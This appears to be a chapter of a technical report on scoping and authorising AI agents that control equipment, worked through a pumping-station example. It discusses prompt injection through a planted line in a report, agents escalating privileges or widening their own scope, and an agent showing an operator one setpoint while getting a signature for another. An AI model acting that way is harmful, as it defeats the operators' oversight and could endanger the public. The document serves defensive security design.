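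Capabilities also have a formal limit. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk compared two security schemes for a small programming language. Access control checks a program's permission whenever it writes to a location in memory, while capabilities prevent the program from ever obtaining a reference that it may not write to. The paper proves that capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler but cannot prevent every confused deputy attack. The remaining attacks use what the paper calls implicit designation. A rough equivalent at the station would be a false demand forecast that never mentions a setpoint but leads the agent to raise the pressure, using a token it properly holds. Capabilities stop all such attacks only under restrictions that, by the paper's account, make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

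Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance instead, which means recording whose data has influenced each value. David C relays a cruder version from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a language model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. The contractor has no permissions at this station, so the pumping agent would have none either after reading the contractor's report. The planted line would then fail, but the agent would also be unable to adjust the pumps for as long as the report could influence it. The owner would probably need one agent to read reports and another to run the pumps, with something safer than free text passing between them.

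The argument therefore still holds after the capability critique, but it supports a narrower claim. A rule about issuers limits the hijacked agent to pressures below 4.5 bar. Within that limit, the station needs another check on whose information the agent is acting on.

### Five kinds of rule for one command

If the setpoint is 4.4 bar and the agent asks for 5.0 bar at six in the evening, the result depends on the kind of rule the owner has written.

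| Rule | What the station checks | Result for the agent's command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer-based | The issuer's own limits | Refused, since the agent's ceiling is 4.5 bar | A hijacked agent keeps its whole scope |
| Role-based | The limits of the issuer's role | Accepted if the agent has the operators' role | One role may cover issuers with very different error rates |
| Attribute-based | Listed facts about the issuer, the command and the situation | Accepted if, say, hydrants are open and an operator is present | Someone has to keep the facts accurate |
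| Capability-based | A token for this setpoint and range | Accepted if the agent holds a token that covers 5.0 bar | The token may reach someone the owner never considered |
| Intent-based | The purpose of the command | Accepted if the purpose is on an approved list | The agent may state a false purpose |

Roles save work when many people do the same job. Gekker and colleagues observe that existing access management systems assume humans with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, which short-lived agents don't have. Putting the agent in the operators' role is tempting because that role already exists, but the station then accepts a command for 5.0 bar from either an operator or the agent.

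An attribute-based rule can use the issuer, the measured error rate and the harm a refusal would cause, so it can follow the break-even calculation more closely than a fixed ceiling can. For instance, it can let the agent go to 5.0 bar during a fire. But an attacker might falsify any fact the rule uses. If the station learns about fires from a text message that the agent summarises, the fire condition offers very little protection.

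With capabilities, the station does not have to check who sent a command. An operator could give the agent a token that allows one change to 5.0 bar and expires at seven o'clock, and the agent would not need to be on any list. The owner still has to decide which agents should get such tokens, and that decision depends on the same error rates as before.

Intent-based permissions may allow a system to take account of purpose. Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* argues that ordinary rules cover what an agent does but not why. An agent that deletes data might be doing a routine cleanup or something unauthorised, and the permission system can't distinguish the two. Under an intent-based rule, an agent could read a customer's personal details to resolve a support ticket but not to train a model. The article proposes using such checks alongside rules about actions.

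In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat proposes combining identity, declared intent and context. Permissions would activate only when the agent's declared purpose and circumstances match approved parameters, with further checks as it works. Unexpected write operations, for example, would count as a sign that the agent had strayed from its task. Apelblat is chief executive of Token Security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Neither article reports a test of how often such checks catch a misused agent.

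Comparing behaviour with a declared purpose would catch some mistakes at the station. If the agent's declared purpose is to meet evening demand and it then tries to open a drain valve, the mismatch is obvious. The request for 5.0 bar is harder to judge, because raising the pressure is a normal way to meet evening demand. A hijacked agent would declare that purpose, and so would one that had simply misread the demand figures. The check is more useful if an operator records the purpose before the agent starts work, in a place where the agent cannot change it. The station would then rely on the operator's statement of the purpose, and could treat it as one more attribute in the rule.

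## How a system establishes who issued a command

A ceiling of 4.5 bar for the agent is useful only if the pumping station can tell the agent's commands from the operator's. The station has to rely on credentials, which show who held a key but not who made the decision. Credentials are better evidence of who made the decision when each person and each agent has a key that nobody else can use.

### Giving the agent its own credential

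The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it log in as the person who uses it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls this a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the person or system that operates it.

The agent must also have no access to the operator's credentials. If it runs under the operator's account on the operator's computer, it can often use the operator's saved passwords and open sessions, even if it has its own login. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, which limits what they can access.

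Some credentials are weak evidence of who sent a command, even when the owner issues them to only one agent. A static API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and anyone who has a copy can send it too. Ordinary access tokens have the same weakness, and are called bearer tokens because whoever bears one can use it. NIST notes that both are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A better design gives the agent a private key that signs each request and never leaves the agent's machine. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), one of the protocols NIST recommends, ties a token to such a key, so a copy of the token is useless without the key.

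An agent may also act without a request from a person. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from those started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent's request. In the second case, there may be no user to record beside the agent, but the record can still name an owner. This fits an argument by Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, that every agent should have a human who approves what it can do.

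### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind many screens that ask whether an app may use someone's account. It gives the app a token with limited rights, so the app never needs the password. An extension from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program trade one token for another. The new token can name both the person the program acts for (the subject) and the program itself (the actor).

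Suppose an operator called Lee wants the pumping agent to manage the evening pressure. Commands go through a gateway, a component outside the agent that accepts or refuses each one.

1. Lee logs in to the station's token server and receives a token that names Lee. Lee's software passes it to the agent.
2. The agent obtains a token that names the agent, using its own credential.
3. The agent sends both to the token server, with Lee's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also states which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
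4. The server verifies both tokens and checks that this agent may act for Lee. Lee's token can itself contain a field, `may_act`, that names the permitted actor.
5. The server issues a new, short-lived token that names them both.
6. The agent sends this token to the gateway with each command. The gateway checks the server's signature, the expiry time and both names before it applies the station's limits.

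The token that Lee hands over in the first step should work only at the token server. If the gateway also accepted it, the agent could skip the exchange and act as Lee.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "station-token-server",
  "aud": "pump-gateway",
  "exp": 1794334500,
  "scope": "pressure:write",
  "sub": "operator-lee",
  "act": { "sub": "pump-agent-1" }
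}
```

The `sub` field names the subject and `act` names the actor. Together they express the compound identity that Abadi and colleagues write as "G for O". The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, not the person or agent that issued the command. The `aud` field names the only system that should accept the token, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 18:15 UTC on 10 November 2026.

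RFC 8693 also allows the server to return a token that names only Lee. The standard's term for this is impersonation, because nobody can then tell the agent from Lee. The gateway would also treat the agent as Lee, and apply Lee's ceiling of 6.0 bar, if it ran older software that reads `sub` and ignores `act`. The owner can guard against this second problem by giving agents' tokens a different `aud` value, which the older software would reject.

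If the pumping agent passes the job to a second agent, the next token can hold one `act` field inside another, with the outer field naming the second agent and the inner field naming the first. Under the standard, the receiving system bases its decision on the current actor and treats earlier ones as information only. This is looser than Abadi and colleagues' scheme, which compares every name in the chain with the access list. An owner who wants to refuse commands that passed through a particular agent has to do so when the token server decides whether to issue the next token.

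The exchange also doesn't show that Lee knows about any particular command, because Lee approved an evening's work and the agent may send a dozen setpoints under the same token.

### Finer requests and workload identities

An ordinary OAuth scope is a short label like `pressure:write`, with no natural place for a number. Rich Authorization Requests, another extension, lets a program request permissions in a structured form. The pumping agent could request permission to set the outlet pressure between 3.5 and 4.5 bar, and the token could carry those limits to the gateway.

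In the second step of the exchange, the agent has to prove that it is `pump-agent-1`. If it used a password stored in a configuration file, anyone who copied the file could impersonate it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, avoids this by giving identities to running programs. In SPIRE, software that implements the framework, a helper on the same machine checks properties of the program requesting an identity, such as the user account it runs under or the software image it came from. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token in its own name, which it can use as the actor token.

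A workload identity belongs to a running program, which can be too coarse to identify an agent. Two agents inside one program may share an identity. If the program calls a language model over the internet, the supplier could also replace the model without changing anything that SPIRE checks. Since an agent's error rate depends on its model and prompt, the name `pump-agent-1` might then refer to an agent the owner has never tested.

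### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. One aim is for access systems to distinguish agent identities from human ones and to manage agents ranging from those that need a person's approval to those that act alone. The project would also link agents to specific users, log actions under the agent's identity and track where prompts and input data came from.

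Much of the paper consists of questions for the industry. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, and how to bind it to a human's identity when a person approves an action. They limit the first phase to agents inside an enterprise and suggest uses in office work, security and software development. Applying the project's approach to pumps would raise further problems, because many control networks can't carry the tokens it relies on.

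*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In response to a separate NIST request for views on securing agents, filers including Okta and Cloudflare wanted agents to have unique, verifiable credentials, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). Both companies sell identity and access products, so their support for more agent credentials is unsurprising. The institute also reports a consensus that NIST's general digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

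In its August post, which drew on responses to the concept paper, NIST described the problem as easier to solve inside a company than among consumers. A business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for login devices, is looking at agent authenticators that would be bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse on 15 September.

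*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post published in October, sets out ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and there should be a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide with worked examples. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026.

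### How AWS marks requests from agents

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has a way to separate agents from people even when they share a login. It applies to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. AWS runs several MCP servers for its customers. When an agent asks one of them to read or delete a file, the server forwards the request under the customer's own credentials and adds two facts, which AWS calls context keys:

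- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any MCP server that AWS manages.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` gives the name of that server.

The service that receives the request then checks it against the customer's existing permissions, which can refer to either key, as AWS explains.

Suppose the water company keeps its pressure records in S3, AWS's file storage. This policy stops agents from deleting them:

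```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteObjectVersion"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::pressure-records/*",
    "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } }
  }]
}
```

An AWS policy can deny the deletion of records when the request contains a key that marks it as coming through a managed server. A denial in AWS overrides any permission for the same action, so an agent that uses an engineer's login through the server can't delete the records, even if the engineer is allowed to. The engineer can still delete them directly, because the denial doesn't apply to a request without the key.

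A rule meant for agents can also block people by accident when a key is missing. One of AWS's sample policies is meant to keep agents from managing clusters of machines through any server except the one built for that job. It denies every request whose server name is not equal to that server's. But AWS's permission system treats a missing value as "not equal", so the policy would also block engineers who connect directly. Another AWS sample avoids this by also requiring `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to be true before it denies a request. AWS also warns that denials written for its earlier, server-specific permissions no longer have any effect, so a company that relied on them may no longer be blocking agents.

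AWS's managed MCP servers insert the context keys inside AWS, where the caller cannot forge them. AWS treats a customer's own MCP server like any other program with a login, so the customer has to mark the server's requests as coming from an AI agent. The customer can change the server's code to request temporary credentials with a tag, such as `AccessType` set to `AI`, and write the deny rule to check for it. If someone alters the server to leave the tag out, the deny rule no longer applies. The customer can reduce this risk by configuring the server's role, the identity it takes on, to refuse any session without the tag. Giving that role no permission to delete anything is safer still.

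The mark shows the route a request took, not necessarily who sent it. Many coding agents can run commands on the user's computer, and a deletion sent that way goes straight to AWS without passing through an MCP server, so it looks exactly like one sent by the engineer. AWS accepts this limit and advises companies to rely on narrow permissions for the underlying login or to remove the agent's general-purpose tools.

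The same caution applies when one service calls another. The managed server marks the request it forwards. If that request starts a cloud function, and the function then deletes records under its own role, the deletion is a new request from a different identity. An owner should generally assume that the mark reaches the first service but does not carry over to what that service then does independently. To prevent such deletions, the owner can stop agents from starting these functions or remove the delete permission from the functions' role.

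### What control protocols can say about the issuer

The station's gateway can read tokens, but its PLC probably can't. The protocol that carries the command determines what information the PLC can receive about the issuer.

| Protocol | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Modbus | The network address of the sending machine | Who issued the command |
| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Which numbered user's key answered a challenge | Whether a person or an agent uses that number |
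| IEC 62351-8 | A named subject and a role | Whether someone in the "operator" role is human |
| OPC UA | The client program and, separately, its user | Whether the user was at the keyboard |
| MAVLink 2 signing | That the sender had the shared key | Which holder of the key sent the message |

Modbus dates from 1979 and is still common. If the station's PLC stores pressure in hundredths of a bar, the core of a command for 5.0 bar is five bytes: one that means "write a register", two for the register's number, and two for the value 500. On a network, a short header adds a transaction number and the number of the receiving device, but neither identifies the issuer. The connection identifies the machine that opened it, but that will be the SCADA server no matter who issued the command. A newer secure version of Modbus adds encryption and certificates, which can contain a role, but both ends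 have to support it.

Many water and electricity utilities use the DNP3 protocol to communicate with remote sites. With version 5 of its Secure Authentication feature, a remote device can respond to an important command with a challenge. The sender must return a code calculated from the challenge, the command and a secret key that belongs to a numbered user. The owner could assign one number to Lee and another to the agent. In practice, the SCADA server may hold everybody's keys and select one for each command, so the remote device relies on the server to use the right one.

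IEC 62351-8 is a standard for role-based access in power systems. Its predefined roles include viewer, operator and engineer, but none is for AI agents. The standard lets an owner define more roles, and a separate role for an AI agent would keep the agent from inheriting the operators' limits.

OPC UA, a newer industrial protocol, fits the problem best because it can identify both the client program and the user. The program proves its identity with a certificate when it opens a secure channel, and the user then logs in over that channel. The station could accept a 6.0 bar command from Lee through the control-room software and refuse the same command from Lee through the agent's software. This works only if the owner turns off the anonymous logins and unsecured connections that the protocol also permits.

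MAVLink 2, a protocol that connects drones to their ground stations, lets systems sign each message with a 32-byte secret key that the drone and ground station share. Each message also includes the sending system's ID number, but anyone with the key can sign a message with any number. If an agent on the drone's onboard computer shares the key with the pilot's ground station, it can send commands as the ground station. Signing blocks senders who don't have the key, but it can't support different permissions for a pilot and an agent that share it.

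If the protocol doesn't identify who issued a command, the owner can use a gateway to establish this before the command reaches the PLC. Lee and the agent each log in to the gateway with their own credentials, and the gateway sends plain Modbus to the PLC. A firewall or separate wiring must block every other route to the PLC, because it executes commands from anyone who can connect to it.

A system can also use the register a command writes to, instead of a name, to identify who issued it. The PLC keeps one register for the agent's setpoint and one for the operator's, and its ladder logic limits the agent's setpoint to between 3.5 and 4.5 bar. A firewall that understands Modbus allows the agent's machine to write only to the agent's register. The PLC needs only some spare memory and a few lines of logic, so this method suits old equipment.

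### Proving that a person acted

Separate logins don't prevent an agent from using a session that a person has left open. For commands that only operators may give, the gateway can require something that software alone cannot produce, usually a response from a hardware security key.

When a request for 5.0 bar arrives under Lee's login, the gateway creates a challenge from the exact command and a random number. Lee touches the security key, which signs the challenge with a private key that never leaves the device. Because the signature covers the command, the agent can't reuse it for 5.5 bar. In WebAuthn, the web standard for such devices, the signed reply includes one flag that shows whether somebody was present and another that shows whether the device verified who it was, by fingerprint or PIN. If only the first flag is set, the reply shows that somebody touched the key but not that it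 was Lee.

The owner has to choose the device carefully, because some authenticators are ordinary software that an agent controlling the computer might be able to operate. The gateway can require attestation, in which the device proves its make and model with a key that the manufacturer installed. A fingerprint reader on the device is safer than a PIN typed on a keyboard that the agent can monitor.

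Most security keys have no screen, so Lee has to rely on the display to see which command the key is signing. If the agent controls that display, it could show 4.4 bar while asking Lee to sign for 5.0 bar. The station should therefore show the command on a separate device that the agent cannot access.

An older solution is a key-operated switch on the control panel, wired directly to the PLC. Because no network message can turn the switch, turning it proves that someone was in the pump hall, though not who. An operator working from home cannot use it.

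People may also approve a request without thinking. NIST compares frequent approval requests from agents to attacks that flood a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. It also warns that agents can ask for passwords when they request human input. If Lee had to touch the key for every change of 0.2 bar, the touch would soon be weak evidence that Lee had considered the command. The station would do better to require it only for commands above the agent's 4.5 bar ceiling, and to keep those requests few enough that Lee reads each one.

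### What the log has to record

The log should keep the agent's identity and the person's in separate fields. For AWS's managed MCP servers, the AWS activity log records the engineer's role as the identity and the server's name in a field called `invokedBy`. AWS classifies these calls as data events, which are logged only if the customer turns on logging for them. With a self-managed server, the tag appears in the entry for the start of the session, and an investigator has to match the session's name to later actions.

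Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked NIST for clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution, mainly with purchases by agents in mind. At the pumping station, the entry for a command that the agent drafted and Lee approved might contain:

| Field | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Outlet pressure from 4.4 to 5.0 bar | The message itself |
| Agent | `pump-agent-1` | Signature from the agent's key |
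| Acting for | Lee | Subject field of the token |
| Configuration | Model, prompt version, approval setting | The owner's deployment records |
| Material read | Demand forecast, maintenance report | The agent's software |
| Draft shown | 18:04:06 | The gateway's clock |
| Approval | Lee, 18:04:08 | Signature from Lee's hardware key |
| Result | Accepted, and the pressure reached 5.0 bar at 18:07 | The gateway and the pressure sensor |

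The evidence for these fields varies in strength. A signature is hard to fake, but the list of material comes from the agent's own software, so someone who has taken over the agent might falsify it. The station should also log refused commands, since a run of refusals may be the earliest sign that something is wrong with the agent.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. The gateway can keep the log on a separate machine and include in each entry a hash of the previous one, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. To change an old entry undetected, an intruder would have to recalculate every later hash and replace any copies kept elsewhere.

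Even a perfect log can't show whether an operator approved a draft carefully or without reading it. The entry above shows that the 5.0 bar command was signed with Lee's key two seconds after the draft appeared, but Lee had watched the pressure fall for ten minutes and may have known at once that 5.0 was right. An investigator would have to ask Lee, and could also compare the two seconds with how long Lee usually takes.

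## How scopes are drawn for agents and for operators

Once the gateway identifies a command as coming from the agent acting for Lee, it must check what that pair may do. The owner has to decide this in advance by writing a scope for each issuer and a rule for combining the scopes when an agent acts for a person.

### What a scope contains

The station's scopes have so far been pressure ranges, with a step limit and a waiting time for the agent. A complete scope is a set of permitted combinations of six things:

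- the operation, such as reading a value or changing a setpoint
- the target, such as the outlet pressure or the drain valve
- the parameter values, such as 4.4 bar
- the rate, meaning how far and how often the issuer has recently changed the target
- the time
- the condition of the station, such as whether anyone is working on the pipes

If O, X, V, R, T and Z are the sets of all possible operations, targets, values, rates, times and conditions, a scope S is a subset of their combinations:

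S ⊆ O × X × V × R × T × Z

The gateway accepts a command only if its combination is in the issuer's set, and refuses everything else.

Six separate lists could permit combinations that the scope was meant to exclude. For example, if an agent should only be able to read the drain valve's position and write the pressure setpoint, one list of operations (read, write) and one of targets (valve, setpoint) would also let it write to the valve. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) defines a scope by separate lists of resources, action types and data classifications, plus a list of forbidden combinations of actions. An optional map specifies which actions go with which resources. The scheme leaves checking individual values to other software. That may be acceptable for documents, but at a pumping station, setting the pressure to 4.4 bar and setting it to 5.9 bar are the same action on the same resource,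 so the scope can't allow one and forbid the other.

A step limit alone does not restrict the rate of change enough. The agent may move the setpoint by 0.2 bar every 10 minutes, so it could make six moves an hour, 1.2 bar in total, and drive the pressure up and down all night without leaving its range. Joo and Kim ran their agents in an air-handling plant that also had hourly and cumulative limits on change. An hourly limit of 0.6 bar would stop the pumping agent after three full steps.

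*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an instruction to an agent from a scope. A request like "triage these tickets" expresses a goal that no machine can check. Somebody has to turn that goal into explicit limits on operations, objects, time and further delegation, and if the agent does this itself, it decides its own permissions.

Operators need scopes too. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of control systems that run partly in the cloud, recommends tying people's roles to physical consequences. In its examples, an engineer may upload a new control policy but not approve its deployment, and an operator may trigger an emergency fallback but not modify the optimisation code. At the station, a trainee might be limited to a range of 3.8 to 5.0 bar, while the other operators have 2.0 to 6.0 bar.

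### Inherited, separate and intersected scopes

The option that takes the owner the least work is to let the agent inherit the scope of whoever it acts for. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) calls this full delegation, in which the agent acts for a person without constraints. If Lee may set the pressure to 6.0 bar, an agent acting for Lee may too, no matter how often it makes mistakes that Lee would not.

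The owner can instead give the agent a fixed scope of its own. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, a guide for software developers, calls the equivalent for ordinary programs "application permissions", which only administrators and certain owners can grant. The pumping agent would keep its range of 3.5 to 4.5 bar no matter who was on shift, and could work with nobody logged in. But it would be a confused deputy even without an attacker, because the trainee, who may not go below 3.8 bar, could ask it for 3.5 and the gateway would accept the agent's command.

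A third design permits only what both the operator and the agent may do. Microsoft and GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, both use this intersection when an app acts on behalf of a user. On GitHub, if the app can access repositories A and B and the user can access B and C, the app's token works only for B. If the app may write to B but the user may only read it, the token allows only reading.

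| Design | Agent acting for the trainee | Agent acting for Lee | Agent with nobody logged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited scope | 3.8 to 5.0 bar | 2.0 to 6.0 bar | Nothing |
| Scope of its own | 3.5 to 4.5 bar | 3.5 to 4.5 bar | 3.5 to 4.5 bar |
| Intersection | 3.8 to 4.5 bar | 3.5 to 4.5 bar | Nothing |

The intersection of the agent's and the operator's permissions seems the best default while an operator is present. The agent can never do something its operator may not, and its own limits still apply when it works for a senior operator. The main drawbacks are that the agent cannot act without an operator and cannot have permissions that operators lack, such as making rapid small adjustments. An owner who wants to allow either has to write a separate scope for the agent acting alone, and should keep that scope small.

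### Working out an intersection

The situation can contribute a scope as well. Suppose a crew is repairing a pipe and the owner has set a temporary ceiling of 4.2 bar for everyone. The effective scope is then:

S_effective = S_operator ∩ S_agent ∩ S_context

For a range of pressures, this means taking the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. With the trainee's 3.8 to 5.0 bar, the agent's 3.5 to 4.5 and the maintenance ceiling of 4.2:

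- lower limit = max(3.8, 3.5) = 3.8 bar
- upper limit = min(5.0, 4.5, 4.2) = 4.2 bar

The agent can therefore set any pressure from 3.8 to 4.2 bar for the trainee, still in steps of at most 0.2 bar. If the crew needed a ceiling of 3.7 bar, no permitted setting would be low enough, and someone with a wider scope would have to take over.

The order of the calculation does not affect the result, as Muruaga notes of a similar operation. When two scopes combine, Muruaga's list of permissions shrinks, but the forbidden combinations from both scopes still apply. If the trainee may not open the drain valve and raise the pressure in the same session, neither may the agent acting for the trainee, even if its own scope has no such rule. These rules prevent harm that no single command causes. In Muruaga's example, an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents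 without exceeding either permission.

Limits that are sensible individually can still conflict. If the setpoint is 4.5 bar when the maintenance ceiling comes into force, the agent should lower it to 4.2. Its largest step only brings it down to 4.3, which is above the ceiling, so the gateway refuses the change and the agent is stuck, as it was when an operator left the setpoint at 5.5 bar. The owner can prevent this by having the gateway accept any step that moves an out-of-range setpoint closer to the permitted range.

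A scope may also become outdated because the agent changes. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose that a person who grants authority to an agent should fix at the start both a ceiling, B, and a list of changes to the agent that the grant may survive. If the system later proposes authority P for the agent, the agent gets only P ∩ B, and nothing that happens during the session can raise B. If the supplier replaced the pumping agent's model and that change was not on the list, the monitor would suspend the grant before the agent's next command, even a harmless one for 4.1 bar. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds, but the proof assumes that every command passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly bounds each command's effects.

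### Microsoft's network agents

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an intersection scheme in daily use. It governs access to the network of a major cloud provider, presumably Microsoft, where all six authors work. The network spans hundreds of data centres, and one wrongly configured device can start a regional outage. More than 20 specialised agents work on it, alongside 123 people and more than 60 playbooks, which are fixed sequences of steps that engineers have reviewed, tested and approved in advance.

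The system divides everything that can issue a command into four types:

| Actor | How the system identifies it | Permission to write | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Login with more than one factor | Full | Authentication and training |
| AI agent | A user's token and the agent's own identity | None (read only) | A person's delegated authority |
| Service | Its own managed identity | Within a set scope | Code review |
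| Playbook | A system identity | Within a set scope | Advance authoring and testing |

Each agent request carries a compound identity with three parts. A token from the person who started or delegated the work caps the agent's permissions. The agent's own identity adds restrictions, and the execution context records facts such as the incident being handled and any time limit. The effective permission is the intersection of the three.

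The system then checks the request at five layers, any of which can refuse it. The pumping station could have equivalents for all five:

| Layer | Microsoft's example | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a security group | The agent may connect to the gateway |
| Tool | An agent may use the network-map service but not the device proxy | It may use the pressure controller but not the valve controller |
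| Function | It may look up a device but not update its configuration | It may change the setpoint but not the PLC's program |
| Parameter | It may not name a production environment | It may choose only 3.5 to 4.5 bar |
| Execution context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices | It may act only while an operator is on shift |

Each team writes the rules for the tools it owns, in text files that others must review before a change takes effect. After Microsoft adopted this arrangement in the fourth month, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Malik and colleagues concede that the arrangement relies on each team knowing enough about security to write good rules.

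An access matrix lists what each kind of actor may do to each kind of service. "Workflow engine" here covers the fixed automation that presumably runs the playbooks.

| Actor | Telemetry | Corporate and software-development services | Core platform | Devices through a proxy | Devices directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Read and write | Read and write | Read; write with temporary extra rights | Read and write with temporary extra rights | Emergencies only |
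| AI agent | Read and write | Read and write | Read | Read | Never |
| Workflow engine | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write | Never |

Configuration changes need temporary extra rights, which last at most eight hours and which agents can use only through a playbook. An agent that finds a faulty router cannot reconfigure it directly, so it diagnoses the fault and can hand the repair to a playbook that has permission to make that kind of change. Each of the riskiest writes to production systems needs approval from several people, and an agent may not start the approval process.

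Malik and colleagues justify this last rule by arguing that an actor with unpredictable behaviour should never authorise its own high-risk operations, however good its record. That does not quite explain the rule, because starting a request is different from approving it. A better reason may be that an agent could file so many requests that tired approvers let a bad one through. The rule also means that when an agent finds an urgent fault that no playbook covers, it has to get a person's attention before the approval process can begin.

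### What the Microsoft figures can support

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes in eight months of production use. The system blocked all 47 attempts it detected at privilege escalation, in which an actor tries to gain more access than it has. It also refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at the reported rate of 450 agent operations daily.

These results are encouraging, but they come from people assessing their own employer's system, with no comparison system and no outside test. A harmful change would have counted as authorised if the rules allowed it, so zero unauthorised writes is evidence that the system enforced its scopes, not that the owners drew them well. The rules also denied agents any write to the core platform or to devices, so the figure isn't evidence of how agents would behave with those permissions.

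The count of 47 blocked attempts leaves out any that succeeded unnoticed. Even if the 47 were a random sample of all attempts, blocking every one would be compatible with up to about 6% of attempts succeeding, at 95% confidence. The count also seems low given the paper's remark that agents "regularly" try to use tools outside their scope because they imagine capabilities they don't have, presumably because most of those refusals did not count as escalation.

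The paper's table of actor types gives agents read-only access, but its access matrix lets them write to telemetry and to corporate and software-development services. "Read-only" may describe only the default, or only access to the network itself. The difference could matter because the permission rules are files in a version-controlled repository. If an agent can write to that repository, it can propose a change to its own scope, and the human reviewer becomes the main safeguard.

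An agent still has influence when a playbook performs the writes. Engineers fix the steps of a playbook that restarts a router, but if the agent picks the router, it has made the most important choice. The pumping station's scheduled script had a similar weakness. The playbook's scope has to limit the targets and the number of runs as tightly as if the agent were issuing the command itself.

A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), describes an "execution agent" that repairs network infrastructure, and reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without a person. This is compatible with read-only agents if the execution agent works entirely through playbooks, though the paper describes it as acting on the infrastructure. The paper also reports that fewer than 5% of cases involved an unnecessary repair, and that none of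 these affected customers. An error rate near 5% would be far too high for the pumping station's 5.0 bar command, where the break-even rate was about 0.5%. Such a rate is much easier to accept when the system can undo a repair.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the parameter rules have limits. The rules compare text with patterns, so one that denies names beginning "prod-" would miss an environment called "production-east". A list of permitted names is safer, and another of the paper's examples uses one to allow only three data centres. No text pattern can express a rule such as "never restart both halves of a backup pair". Setting parameter limits is easier for the pumping station, because its most important parameter is a number.

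### Commands reserved for people

Microsoft's matrix lets only people access devices directly, and only in emergencies. For industrial equipment, the December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is a useful starting point for deciding what to reserve for people. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Companies including BP and Cisco contributed to the guidance, which is voluntary.

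The guidance makes people responsible for functional safety, which means keeping equipment from physically harming people or property, and it advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It doesn't list human-only commands, but these two points give the pumping station's owner a fairly clear first group. Only people should be able to move the interlock's 6.5 bar trip point, bypass the interlock or restart the pumps after a trip. The owner should also reserve changes to the agent's scope for people, because limits that the agent can widen don't really restrict it.

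The scope for ordinary setpoints is less clear, because CISA advises limiting active control without a human in the loop but does not ban it. Where AI does update control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when a person has to step in. The station might let the agent adjust the pressure alone while two gauges agree to within 0.1 bar, and require Lee's approval when they don't. For an AI that only predicts when equipment will need maintenance, the guidance describes read-only access, with people putting its recommendations through the usual process for approving changes.

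Another test is whether anyone can undo the command. In a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that an autonomous military system should be free to take low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, but should need a person's explicit authorisation for an irreversible strike. Under this proposal, the system should abort if the authorisation does not arrive within a set time.

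Reversibility is a good guide for pumps, but aborting by default is not always safe there. Doing nothing is usually the cautious choice with a weapon, whereas refusing a command at a pumping station during a fire may leave the hydrants without pressure. The owner needs to choose a fallback for each command, such as holding the present setpoint, returning to a known one or passing control to the ordinary automation.

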